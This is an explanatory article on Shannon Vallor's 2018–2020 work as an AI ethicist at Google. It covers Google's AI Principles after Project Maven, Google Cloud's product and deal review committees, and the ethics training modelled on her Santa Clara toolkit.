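# Shannon Vallor's work as an AI ethicist at Google, 2018–2020

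## How Vallor came to Google and what her role was

Shannon Vallor is an American philosopher who studies how technology shapes people's moral character. From July 2018 until 2020 she worked for Google as an AI ethicist while keeping her professorship at Santa Clara University in California. She started in Google Cloud, the business that sells computing and AI services to other organisations, and helped it set up reviews of its AI products and customer deals. Later she joined a central team that assessed AI projects across the company, and she developed ethics training for staff.

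Google took Vallor on a few weeks after it published its AI Principles, which set out what its AI should do and what the company would refuse to build. The Principles followed staff protests over a military contract.

### Project Maven

The contract was for Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in April 2017. According to its founding memo, the project aimed to turn the department's enormous volume of data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed" (The Washington Times, 2018). Google's work involved drone footage. The military had 1,100 drones, and according to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon wanted machine learning to help analysts interpret the images and better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the 18-month contract in September 2017, held it through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and did not announce it.

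Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to pull out of Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own, and around a dozen employees resigned. Google's executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

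On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Fortune (2018) described the deal as part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Google Cloud, the division at the centre of the dispute, brought Vallor in a month after Greene's announcement.

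### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published the Principles on 7 June. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They begin with seven objectives for AI: it should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy by design, meet high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles. The last objective lists what Google would weigh in judging a use: how close the technology is to a harmful application, whether others already offer it, how many people it will affect, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building one for a specific customer.

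The company then named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

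Much of this needs interpretation. The entry on overall harm looks like a ban, but the text goes on to permit a technology that carries a material risk of harm if Google believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons entry depends on what counts as a "principal purpose", and software that helps an analyst pick out objects in drone footage could arguably fall on either side of it. Google also said that it would go on working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Somebody in the company would have to decide, case by case, what the words covered, and the June text did not say who. (The wording has since changed: Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.)

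Vallor arrived after Google published the Principles, and nothing suggests that she helped write them. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai co-wrote them with a group of experts in 2017. If so, at least some of the drafting came before the Maven protest, although the protest may well explain why Google published a pledge on weapons when it did.

### Vallor before Google

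Vallor had taught since 2003 at Santa Clara, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley, and she came to the study of technology from the philosophy of science. Edinburgh Innovations' *Professor Shannon Vallor*, a profile from her present university, traces the change to a course on technology and ethics that she designed in about 2006, when she was on the tenure track. Her students' anxiety and excitement about smartphones and social media prompted her to write a paper on social media and Aristotle's account of virtue. When she presented it in the Netherlands, she found a community of philosophers already working on technology, and she dropped her earlier research agenda to join them.

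Her book *Technology and the Virtues* came out in 2016. By then she had also published on a subject close to the Maven dispute. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2013 paper on autonomous systems and "moral deskilling" in the military profession, and a 2014 chapter on armed robots and military virtue. She was wary of leaving decisions to machines. "AI is not ready for solo flight", she said in SiliconANGLE's *Danger*, published in February 2018, five months before she started at Google.

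The book belongs to virtue ethics, which asks what character and habits people form. Its main rivals ask which rules people should follow, or which actions have the best results. Virtues are traits such as honesty, courage and compassion, and nobody is born with them. Vallor explained on The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology, that people build them through practice, by copying those who already have them and then adjusting to circumstances. Her example was courage, which looks different in a soldier in battle and in a medical professional who must perform a painful procedure on a child. Knowing how to adjust is itself a virtue, called practical wisdom. On a Carnegie Council (2022) podcast, she described it as the ability to act well without "a map or a rulebook" for the situation.

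*Technology and the Virtues* adds that if people become what they repeatedly do, a technology that changes what they do every day also changes who they become. Vallor had watched this happen to her students with Facebook and to herself with Twitter. She also thought that technologies used worldwide needed more than Western moral theory. Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist writers disagree about what the virtues are, but she found that they recommend some of the same practices for acquiring them, including self-examination and careful attention to other people.

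Google had just written itself a list of rules, which might make a philosopher from this tradition seem an odd choice, and it has not publicly explained why it chose Vallor. There were practical reasons to consider her. Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has long-standing ties to local business, and Vallor led training sessions there for corporate leaders and wrote free teaching materials on ethics for software engineers and data scientists. A more speculative, philosophical reason is that practical wisdom is meant for roughly the situation of a reviewer who has to judge a new product using a short list of broad principles.

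### The job

Wendell Wallach, a fellow ethicist and the host of the Carnegie Council podcast, introduced Vallor by saying that Google, with its ethics under challenge, "approached her to serve as a consulting AI ethicist for its cloud AI initiative". Vallor thanked him for the introduction and did not correct it. Who at Google approached her, and what they asked for, is not public.

The fullest official description of Vallor's work is in *Shannon Vallor*, a profile on Google's research site. According to the profile, she started in July 2018 as a consulting AI Ethicist for Google Cloud, where she helped set up the unit's AI Principles reviews. In December 2018 she became a Visiting Researcher, Google's title for an outside academic who works with the company for a limited time. While continuing her work for Cloud, she joined the then-new Responsible Innovation team in the Global Affairs division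 and became one of Google's "Advanced Technology Advisors". She also developed workshops, presentations and self-service training modules on technology ethics for various audiences at Google.

In November 2018, early in Vallor's time at Google, the host of the MIND & MACHINE podcast wrote in the show notes to *Tech & Artificial Intelligence Ethics with Silicon Valley Ethicist Shannon Vallor* (2018) that she worked with the Google Cloud AI team "on a regular basis", helping it to "shape and frame difficult issues". Karina Montilla Edmonds of Google Cloud AI had introduced Vallor to the host, so at least one person on the Cloud side was happy to put her forward in public.

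It is harder to tell how much authority came with the titles. Google's profile describes Vallor's work as assistance and advice. It does not define "Advanced Technology Advisor" or mention any power to approve, delay or stop anything.

The team she joined is better documented. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, from 2019, the Responsible Innovation team handled the day-to-day assessment of AI projects, developed standards and established precedents for later decisions. Its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Some worked part-time, which fits an academic with another job. The report also describes a separate group of senior experts from across Google's parent company, Alphabet, who had the authority to make launch decisions, and a group of senior executives above them who took the most difficult cases.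 The safer reading is that Vallor advised these decision-makers rather than being one of them. Her adviser title could mean that she was one of the senior experts, but Google's profile doesn't link her to that group, and a visiting academic would be an unusual choice for a role with that much authority.

Vallor remained a Santa Clara professor while she worked at Google. Her CV lists the university's Regis and Dianne McKenna chair for 2018 to 2020, the same years as the Google job, and a Santa Clara student who interviewed her for Kampfe, in *On Data Ethics*, published in January 2019, introduced her with both posts. Her CV gives her Google title as "AI Ethicist and Visiting Research Scientist", while Google calls her a "Visiting Researcher", but the difference does not seem significant.

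### What is not public

Vallor has said little about particular cases. In November 2019, when she had been with the company for over a year, an interviewer for the Scottish magazine FutureScot found her "understandably guarded about the detail of that work". She was willing to talk about flawed systems in general. One of her examples was a system that DeepMind, an AI company also owned by Alphabet, had built to predict acute kidney disease from the records of military veterans. Most of the veterans were men, and the system worked less well for women. She seems to have been reticent about what she had seen in her own job, but not about Alphabet as a whole.

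A confidentiality agreement would explain this, and companies commonly ask consultants to sign one, but neither Google nor Vallor has published one or confirmed that one exists. Her pay is not public, nor is whether Google paid her directly or through her university.

The only information on Vallor's hours comes from Edinburgh Innovations, which reports that she took time out of her academic schedule to work "half-time" at Google but doesn't say whether she did so for the whole period. My guess is that this describes the larger job that began in December 2018 better than the first few months of consulting.

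The end date is also vague. Her CV and Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Shannon Vallor* give only the years, 2018 to 2020. She moved to Scotland in February 2020, so the work most likely ended early that year, although she could have continued remotely for a while.

Vallor described the experience most directly in 2022, in the University of Edinburgh's *Towards a technomoral future*. She recalled seeing from the inside how a technology company works and helping Google's teams to "better understand the ethical impact of AI products". She called it one of the most important and rewarding learning experiences of her life and said it made her research far better. A university's profile of its own professor is unlikely to include complaints about a former employer, but the work she describes there is the same advisory work that Google describes.

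### The move to Edinburgh

Vallor left California for the University of Edinburgh, where she became the first holder of the Baillie Gifford Chair, a professorship in the ethics of data and AI. The investment firm Baillie Gifford supports the chair as part of a £5 million pledge for research on emerging technologies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ethics of data and AI are focus of appointment*. She arrived in February 2020, as the university had announced, a few weeks before the UK's first pandemic lockdown.

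According to Edinburgh Innovations, Vallor left Santa Clara because she wanted to train PhD students and run large interdisciplinary projects, and she could do neither there. Her published accounts of the move do not suggest any quarrel with Google.

In August 2020 she launched the Centre for Technomoral Futures, a research and teaching centre within the Edinburgh Futures Institute, and became its director. A ten-year gift from Baillie Gifford supports it. The name refers to her view that technical and moral knowledge have grown apart and need to be reunited. University of Edinburgh's *Centre bridges gap between tech and morality* lists the fields in which the centre's first five PhD students were to study the ethics of data and AI: agriculture, medicine, social robotics, education and finance. Vallor still holds the chair and now co-directs the centre with Emily Sullivan. She and Ewa Luger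 of Edinburgh College of Art also direct BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a £15.9 million national programme that brings arts and humanities researchers into work on responsible AI.

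## Reviewing Google Cloud's products and customer deals

When Vallor started at Google Cloud in July 2018, Google was still working out how to apply its month-old AI Principles to products. Cloud's particular difficulty was that it both sold general tools, which other organisations may use in ways Google never sees, and built custom systems for individual customers. It set up a separate review process for each kind of work, and both were part of a company-wide system.

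### Reviews across the company

Google announced the company-wide system in December 2018, when the Responsible Innovation team, the senior experts and the council of executives were already in place. The council also decided cases that affected several products. It was called the Advanced Technology Review Council and had over a dozen top executives and engineers, according to a Reuters story that Claims Journal carried in September 2021. Vallor may have advised the council, since her title, Advanced Technology Advisor, resembles its name.

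Any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), reviewers also searched the company's pipeline for risky projects. An undated one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes what happened next. Reviewers worked out which Principles applied to a project and estimated the scale of its possible benefits and harms. They consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and looked for similar cases Google had already decided. If they found a problem, they suggested changes, and the project team adjusted its plans. Then the reviewers decided whether the project should go ahead, unless the decision belonged to the executive council.

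Google compared its use of earlier cases to case law, in which past judgments guide later ones. The central team kept a library of case studies, and new decisions could be added to it as precedents. Repeated cases about one technology could lead to a company-wide policy, as happened with software that generates speech. Precedents should help teams with similar projects get similar answers. But the library is internal, so outsiders cannot check whether Google follows its precedents.

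By December 2018 Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. Google said most projects fit the Principles. It changed some of them. In research on visual speech recognition, for example, it spelled out the model's limits and its benefits for people who need assistance. In "a small number" of cases it held a product back.

### Cloud's two committees

Tracy Frey, who directed product strategy and operations for Cloud AI, told reporters that Cloud had adopted a similar review process even before Google released the Principles, according to Synced's *A look at Google's efforts to earn public trust through ML fairness* (2020). Vallor therefore seems to have helped develop a process that already existed in some form, which fits Google's description of her as "assisting with the implementation" of Cloud's reviews.

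Frey (2020) gave the fullest account of the reviews in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, a post on Google Cloud's blog. One process covered Cloud's own AI products, including those already on sale when the reviews began. Reviewers assessed the risks and opportunities under each of the Principles, then discussed the product in a live meeting. They talked about fairness, their own biases, and how their experiences might differ from those of the people a product would affect. The process produced an "alignment plan" for each generally available product, in effect a plan for keeping it within the Principles.

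The other process covered deals in which Cloud would build custom AI for a customer. It took place well before anyone signed a contract, when Cloud could still refuse fairly easily. Cloud had already reviewed its standard products, so the reviewers could concentrate on what was unusual about the customer's plans.

The committee that reviewed products was called "Iced Tea," and the one that reviewed deals was called "Lemonaid." Kahn (2022) reported in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* that Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, said he thought both names were acronyms whose full versions people had forgotten. The names appeared in the press in 2021, and it is unclear whether the committees used them in Vallor's time.

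Moore gave Kahn an example of each committee's work. Iced Tea considered software that would detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. The purpose was good, but managers might also use it to obstruct a union, and a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents in public places. Google was therefore wary of building it. Lemonaid considered a project for a customer who wanted to measure how stressed callers to a support line were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google did not take on the project because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity.

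Lemonaid had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. It needed a quorum to make decisions. Reviewers from the central team joined Cloud's reviews to keep decisions consistent with those elsewhere in Google. Frey, who sat on both committees, wrote that the standing members came from across the company and ranged from junior staff to senior executives. Several had backgrounds in social science, philosophy or ethics. Vallor would fit that description, but Frey named nobody and was writing in September 2020, after Vallor's move to Edinburgh.

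A review could end in approval or refusal, but Cloud might also narrow a product to one use, restrict customers through its terms of service, drop the product, or publish guidance such as a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. Some decisions changed products that customers already used. For example, Cloud removed gender labels from Cloud Vision, its image-analysis service.

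The executive council could also prompt Cloud to reconsider an older product. In 2020 the council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The next year Iced Tea began reviewing a 2015 Cloud service that sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and the committee blocked 13 more emotions that Cloud had planned to add, according to Claims Journal.

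Refusals were probably uncommon. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), which covers a later period, most of the central team's reviews ended in approval if the project team applied the reviewers' suggestions. A high approval rate could mean that reviewers were lenient, that they fixed most problems along the way, or that staff stopped proposing projects they expected to fail. Google has not published enough about refused projects for outsiders to tell which.

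### Why Cloud had no checklist

Frey and almost everyone she knew who did similar work had tried to write a checklist, which would have been quicker than a committee of 20. She concluded that it was "not possible". The right decision depended on the technology, the data, the use, and where and how the customer would apply it, and even similar cases were never the same. She also found that the Principles "rarely give us direct answers".

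A checklist might ask whether the software analyses images of people, but for the safety-equipment detector the answer would be yes whether the customer was a factory trying to prevent injuries or a government hunting its opponents. Adding a question about the customer would help with that case, but the next case would depend on some other detail. Moore was just as sceptical of automating the work, and told Kahn that he got angry when people claimed to have an automatic system for catching such problems.

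Frey's position is close to Vallor's idea of practical wisdom. Vallor may have influenced it, but Frey did not mention her, and people who review difficult cases for a living could easily reach the same view on their own.

Relying on judgement has drawbacks. Frey admitted that the work was hard to measure and often subjective. It also depends on people speaking up, perhaps against a senior colleague's product, and she wrote that Cloud spent considerable time making reviewers feel safe enough to do so. Cloud did end up with some firm rules, because a committee that keeps seeing the same kind of case has good reason to settle it once. The credit-scoring decision below became one of these rules.

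### Cloud AI Hub

The Cloud AI Hub was an online library where organisations could find and share ready-made AI components, including trained models. Much of the content would come from outside Google, so reviewers had to consider whether Google should host material that it could not fully check against its Principles. They worried that people might upload components with harmful uses, abuse the service or present misleading information.

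The product team responded with several safeguards, which Google described in its 2019 report:

- It designed the library so that users would help to assess models for usefulness and unfair bias.
- It planned a reputation system to show which contributors had expertise, along with guidance on finding trustworthy content.
- It wrote terms of service specifically for the library.
- It promised to remove problematic content, and to add tools for testing fairness as they became available.

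Google decided that these safeguards were enough and launched the library. They left much of the checking to users, and at least two were still only planned. Google's account stops soon after the launch, so it is hard to say how well the safeguards worked. The review took place within a year of the Principles' publication, and Vallor was probably at Cloud for at least part of it.

### Facial recognition

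Customers in several industries had asked Cloud for facial recognition. The obvious product was a general-purpose API, which they could build into their own software to match faces for almost any purpose. Google decided in 2018 not to offer one, "despite potential business opportunities", as it later wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). In its December 2018 announcement, however, Google had said only that it would hold off until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions".

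Cloud then considered offering a narrower tool that would recognise only celebrities. Media companies wanted to search their huge film and video archives for particular actors, and this tool would let them. The main risk was that somebody would repurpose it for surveillance. Google held its own reviews and also commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility).

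BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) warned that, because there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, the database might include children or people who had never properly consented. It also found that celebrities can be vulnerable, since they attract far more harassment than most people and labelled images could help someone make fake or hateful content about them. BSR considered mainstream film less risky than news or closed-circuit television footage. Once governments knew that media companies could find a given person in their archives, they might also demand the removal of footage of politically active celebrities.

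BSR recommended a narrow definition of "celebrity", limits on content, an opt-out and vetting of customers, and Google adopted all four. Two of its product managers, Barnes and Schwartz (2019), announced the tool on 30 October 2019 in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*. It recognised a fixed list of several thousand people, mainly actors and athletes who had chosen to appear on screen for a living. Customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use. They had to pass a manual check that they were an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, and they could search only professionally produced content.

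The fixed list looks like the strongest of these safeguards because it does not depend on the customer's honesty. A company that broke the terms could still misuse the tool against an actor, but not against a private individual. The opt-out is weaker because celebrities have to learn that the tool exists before they can ask to be removed.

Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not examine data on the tool's performance, so it did not assess whether the tool recognised some racial groups less accurately than others. Google said it had done "extensive fairness testing" separately. BSR also warned that Google had little insight into how customers would use the tool, and that customers Google turned away could buy a similar product elsewhere. This is still the best documented of Cloud's cases, and an outside organisation clearly influenced the product.

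### Credit scoring

In September 2020 a financial services company asked Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Cloud had commercial reasons to agree, since it already had large banks as customers and expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Frey described what followed in an interview with Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal carried.

Lemonaid discussed the proposal for weeks. The system would have to learn from past data, so if lenders had treated people of colour and other marginalised groups unfairly, it might learn to do the same to new applicants. In October, the committee voted unanimously against the project.

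The safeguards from the other two cases, vetting and terms of service, would not have helped much here. They are meant to stop customers from misusing a product, but a credit-scoring system could discriminate even if the lender used it exactly as intended.

Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Frey and her counterpart in sales wanted a broader ruling. The committee therefore decided to decline all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns about bias. It told the sales team that Cloud still hoped to develop credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

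This is good evidence that the process could lead Google to give up business. But Google chose to tell this story and did not name the customer, and the amount of money it gave up is not public.

Vallor had moved to Edinburgh before the October 2020 vote, so she probably did not take part. One or more of the three earlier refusals may have come during her last months at Google. No known source connects her to any of them or to any other specific decision, and it is not public whether she ever sat on either committee.

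### Independence and the external council

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such far-reaching decisions alone. They argued that internal ethics committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits how much they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe favoured external oversight. He said that transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but he did not think they were realistic.

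Google, Microsoft and IBM, whose committees all featured in the story, replied that they would welcome clear regulation, like car safety rules, as long as it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology. They also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. Their reply makes a reasonable case for regulation, but it does not show that the committees are independent. The financial argument also holds only when the responsible choice is profitable, at least in the long run. When it is not, a company that refuses a deal may lose it to a competitor.

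Frey had defended Cloud's secrecy a year earlier. She wrote that publishing every decision would breach Google's commitments to privacy and that no decision would please everyone. She wanted people to understand how Cloud decided, since that could build trust even among those who disagreed. However, describing a process doesn't help people much in judging whether its decisions are good. Customers have a legitimate interest in keeping unsigned deals confidential, but Google could probably have published more cases without naming the customers.

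Google had tried to bring in a standing group of outsiders. On 26 March 2019, Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council was to meet four times that year to consider hard questions under the Principles, such as facial recognition. Its members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti.

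Two other appointments caused trouble. Dyan Gibbens's was contentious so soon after Project Maven because her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, drew the most anger. On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it. Acquisti resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. One was BSR's assessment, published that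 October.

The council might not have achieved much even with different members. In *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a range of experts what had gone wrong. Several said that such a board needs real authority, including the power to stop projects, whereas Google had planned an advisory one. Irina Raicu, who directed the internet ethics programme at Vallor's own university, Santa Clara, doubted that four meetings a year could change how Google developed its products. The internal committees had an advantage here because they met regularly and could refuse a deal before anyone signed it.

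Vallor was working in Walker's division when Google announced the council and when the company abandoned it. She was not among the experts the magazine asked, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on the council at the time. It is unknown whether she helped plan it.

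## Teaching ethics to Google's staff

A review begins only after someone proposes a project, and by then the engineers may have made many of the important choices. Google also taught its staff to notice ethical problems themselves. Vallor's part in this teaching is easier to trace than her part in the reviews, because Google modelled its first ethics course on materials she had co-written at Santa Clara.

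### Ethics in Technology Practice

*Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018) is a free collection of materials for running ethics workshops inside technology companies. It includes a teaching guide, an introduction to ethical theory, case studies and a toolkit. Brian Green directed technology ethics at Santa Clara's Markkula Center, where Raicu also worked. Vallor wrote the tools in collaboration with them, according to *Ethics in Tech* (2018), the Omidyar Network press release that launched the collection on 1 August. Omidyar Network, an investment firm set up by eBay's founder and his wife, paid for the project.

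The toolkit carries only Vallor's name and is dated 22 June 2018, so she had finished it before she started at Google in July. *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, by Vallor, Raicu and Green, mentions that they had already tried out some of the materials in a workshop at X, a part of Alphabet formerly known as Google X. People at Google may have heard of her work through that workshop, but nobody has said so.

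### The seven tools

Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, describes seven exercises that teams can build into their normal work, and illustrates each with an invented company.

Ethical risk sweeping borrows from cybersecurity, where companies regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A team meets at set points in a project to look for ways it might harm people. In Vallor's example, a maker of wearable health devices holds a sweep when it proposes a product, at the prototype and testing stages, and after the product ships. Everyone has to bring some risks to the meeting, and managers record useful contributions in performance reviews. Like a security test, a sweep is worthwhile even if it finds nothing.

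Pre-mortems and post-mortems deal with disasters that build up from several small mistakes. After an unexpected death, a hospital team may review the case to learn what went wrong, without trying to punish anyone. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines in advance that its project has failed for ethical reasons and works out how that happened. In Vallor's example, a video game company looks back at a game that players had found exploitative. It learns that staff had anticipated each problem, but the creative, technical and marketing teams communicated so badly that nobody dealt with them.

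To "expand the ethical circle", a team asks which people's interests it has assumed without consulting them. Vallor imagines designers who want to build an app to help young autistic people in social settings. When they talk to autistic activists, they find that many do not see autism as a problem for technology to solve, and would rather other people became more accommodating. The designers go ahead, but keep consulting the people they hope to help.

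Another exercise, "think about the terrible people", asks who might abuse, hack or weaponise a product. Vallor quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said the internet needed so much fixing because "it didn't occur to us that there were criminals". Her example is a tracking device for children's shirt collars. Its designers realise that predators could use it to find unattended children, and that anyone could hide one in a partner's clothes. They shelve the idea until they can restrict it to appropriate uses.

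Case-based analysis involves finding similar past cases, working out how the new one differs, and learning from what happened. Google's reviewers did something like this with their library of precedents. Vallor also wants teams to remember the ethical benefits of their work, which includes asking whether the world would be better off with the product and what they would sacrifice to do it right. The last tool is "closing the loop", in which companies collect data on a product's effects after launch and make somebody responsible for acting on it.

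Vallor's examples describe invented companies that benefit from the exercises. They explain how the tools should work but are not evidence that the tools work in practice.

### Ethics as a habit

Vallor's background in virtue ethics shows in the toolkit's design. She wants teams to use the tools regularly so that "with repetition and habit" they gradually get better at ethical judgement. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Overview of Ethics in Tech Practice* describes the toolkit as "seven habits/routines" and compares ethics to birdwatching. Ethical issues, like birds, are everywhere but can be hard to spot, and people get better at noticing them with practice. Engineers do not need to be moral philosophers, just as most expert birdwatchers are not ornithologists.

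The materials include *Ethical Lenses*, a guide that Vallor, Raicu and Green have revised since 2018. It covers virtue ethics as well as theories based on rights, justice, overall welfare, the common good and care. An engineer using the virtue ethics lens might ask what habits an exemplary engineer would have, or whether future engineers should copy the team's methods.

The toolkit's use of incentives fits less easily with this tradition, in which an honest person values honesty for its own sake. An engineer who reports risks to earn a better performance review may only be learning to please a manager. Vallor anticipates a similar worry and argues that formal procedures make ethics effective rather than inauthentic, because a company gets whatever behaviour it rewards. She uses the term "ethics vaporware", after software that a company announces but never delivers, for a values statement,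 a chief ethics officer and compulsory training without procedures or incentives to support them. Her answer is reasonable, since someone who starts a habit for a reward can later come to value it for its own sake.

### Google's version

Google's internal education team launched "Tech Ethics in Practice" in the last three months of 2018. Google described the course as "modeled on" the Markkula materials. The course added a review of the AI Principles, advice on discussing ethics with colleagues in other jobs, and a guide to where staff could take questions. Most of Google's training sessions mixed engineers and researchers with people from departments such as law, sales and communications.

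A version for leaders focused on setting an example and creating the incentives, performance metrics and formal processes to support responsible work in their teams. Vallor called the absence of these things vaporware. Google also gave this version to senior people who advised on the most difficult AI Principles decisions, so at least some of the people involved in the reviews received the training.

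Google reported in December 2018 that more than 100 employees had tried the course. By mid-2019 the company had trained about 200 in person, including more than 50 senior leaders, at offices in California, Munich and Zurich. By comparison, more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning.

To reach more people, the education team began making a video version with four modules:

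- concepts and history
- how ethicists think about technology
- lenses and frameworks for making decisions
- techniques for applying ethics at Google

This is close to the workshop plan in the *Ethics in Tech Practice* slides by Vallor, Green and Raicu. That plan starts with an introduction, then covers ethical lenses, the toolkit and finally case studies. Google hoped that thousands of employees would take the video course by the end of 2019. An online version was available by the time of Google's 2020 report, which does not give the number of people who had taken it.

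The 2020 report gives a much larger figure for a different course, "AI Principles in Practice", which taught staff to recognise problems under the Principles and escalate them through Google's internal processes. The course launched in late 2019, and more than 2,000 people took it in person before the pandemic closed Google's offices. An hour-long online version followed in spring 2020, and Google put the total at over 10,000 people. No known source credits Vallor with this course, so the 10,000 should not count towards her work.

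Her own contribution is less clear. Google does not say which course her self-service training modules belonged to, but they may well be the four videos, which Google also described as self-service. FutureScot credited her with helping to shape the Markkula courses that Google adapted, "particularly for its cloud service". Most likely, the education team ran the course and Vallor supplied much of the content, first through the original materials and then as an adviser. It is not publicly known whether she taught any of the sessions.

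The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics also continued to teach Alphabet's staff directly. Its *Ethics in Tech Practice* (2019) advertised a day-long workshop at X on 15 October 2019, open only to Alphabet employees, with Raicu as the contact.

### An illustration: copying voices

One of Google's published review cases works well as an illustrative exercise for Vallor's tools. Nothing suggests that the reviewers used her toolkit or that she took part, and the research appeared in September 2018, before Google launched the course.

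Speech software of this type had needed hours of recordings to copy a person's voice. In *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech*, Chen, Assael and colleagues (2018) trained a model on more than 2,000 speakers. It could then learn a new voice from as little as ten seconds of clean speech, though a few minutes gave better results. People could still tell the copies from the real speaker, but a voice-verification system was much worse at this. On one set of recordings, the system scored 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

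A risk sweep would probably identify fraud and break-ins to voice-protected accounts. It might also raise the question of accents, since one of the two test sets contained only American English speakers. Widening the circle of people considered would bring in patients who have lost their voices, who could benefit a great deal because they rarely have long, high-quality recordings of themselves. It would also bring in actors, whose voices other people might copy without permission.

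Thinking about the terrible people would mean considering, for example, a criminal who might phone somebody in the voice of a relative and ask for money. The copy would not need to be perfect, because the victim, unlike the study's listeners, would have no real recording of that person to compare it with. In a pre-mortem, the team might imagine that somebody else turns the published method into an easy-to-use program while banks still trust voice checks. To close the loop, the team would revisit the decision as the technology improved.

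None of this dictates an answer. A team that had done all the exercises could reasonably have published the paper or held it back.

Google's reviewers considered many of the same risks, including deception, voice-activated security and whether the model copied some accents, ages or genders more easily than others. They approved the paper. They thought the potential for misuse was limited because the model needed high-quality recordings, which random internet audio would not provide, and because listeners could tell real voices from copies. But Google did not release the code or the models. This was a sensible compromise, since other researchers could learn from the paper while a criminal would still have had to build the system. Google's later company-wide policy on such software ruled out open-sourcing the models.

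Google's reasons for publishing look weaker than its decision to withhold the code. Actors, politicians and podcasters have plenty of clean recordings online, even if most people do not. The point about listeners does not address voice-activated security, where a machine checks the voice and the paper's results were worrying. The reviewers may have discussed this internally, but Google's short public account does not mention it.

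### Whether the training changed decisions

Google has published attendance figures for its ethics courses, but they do not show whether anyone later decided anything differently. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What Are These Materials?* warned from the start that a single session could not make ethical decision-making part of a company's culture and habits, a limit that a virtue ethicist would expect.

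Better evidence would come from comparing people before and after the training, or with a similar group who had not taken it. Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, counted only studies of these kinds and found 26, even though ethics is a standard part of medical training. Researchers have built suitable tests. The one in *Professional Decision-Making in Research (PDR)* takes about half an hour and has two equivalent versions, so people who take one before a course and the other after it can't rely on remembering the questions. It is also hard to do well just by giving the answers an instructor would like.

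A test measures only how people behave during the test. Google could have used its own records to compare teams that took the course early with similar teams that were still waiting. The records might have shown whether the trained teams asked for reviews sooner and whether reviewers found fewer problems that those teams had missed. The results would need careful interpretation, since a team might request more reviews because it was more alert or because its projects were riskier. Google does not appear to have published any measure of this kind for either course. Vallor's toolkit sets a higher standard, since team leaders are supposed to decide how they will document and evaluate the results of each tool.

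The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has not published much more. In *Helping Build Ethical Technology*, its staff said they were "making a real impact", but the evidence they gave was growing demand and appreciative audiences.

The closest evidence comes from a separate Google programme of workshops for whole teams. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) argued that training individuals has limited effects because one convinced engineer may not be able to persuade everyone else. They left measuring the programme's effects to later work. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) still had no formal outcome measures after more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 people.

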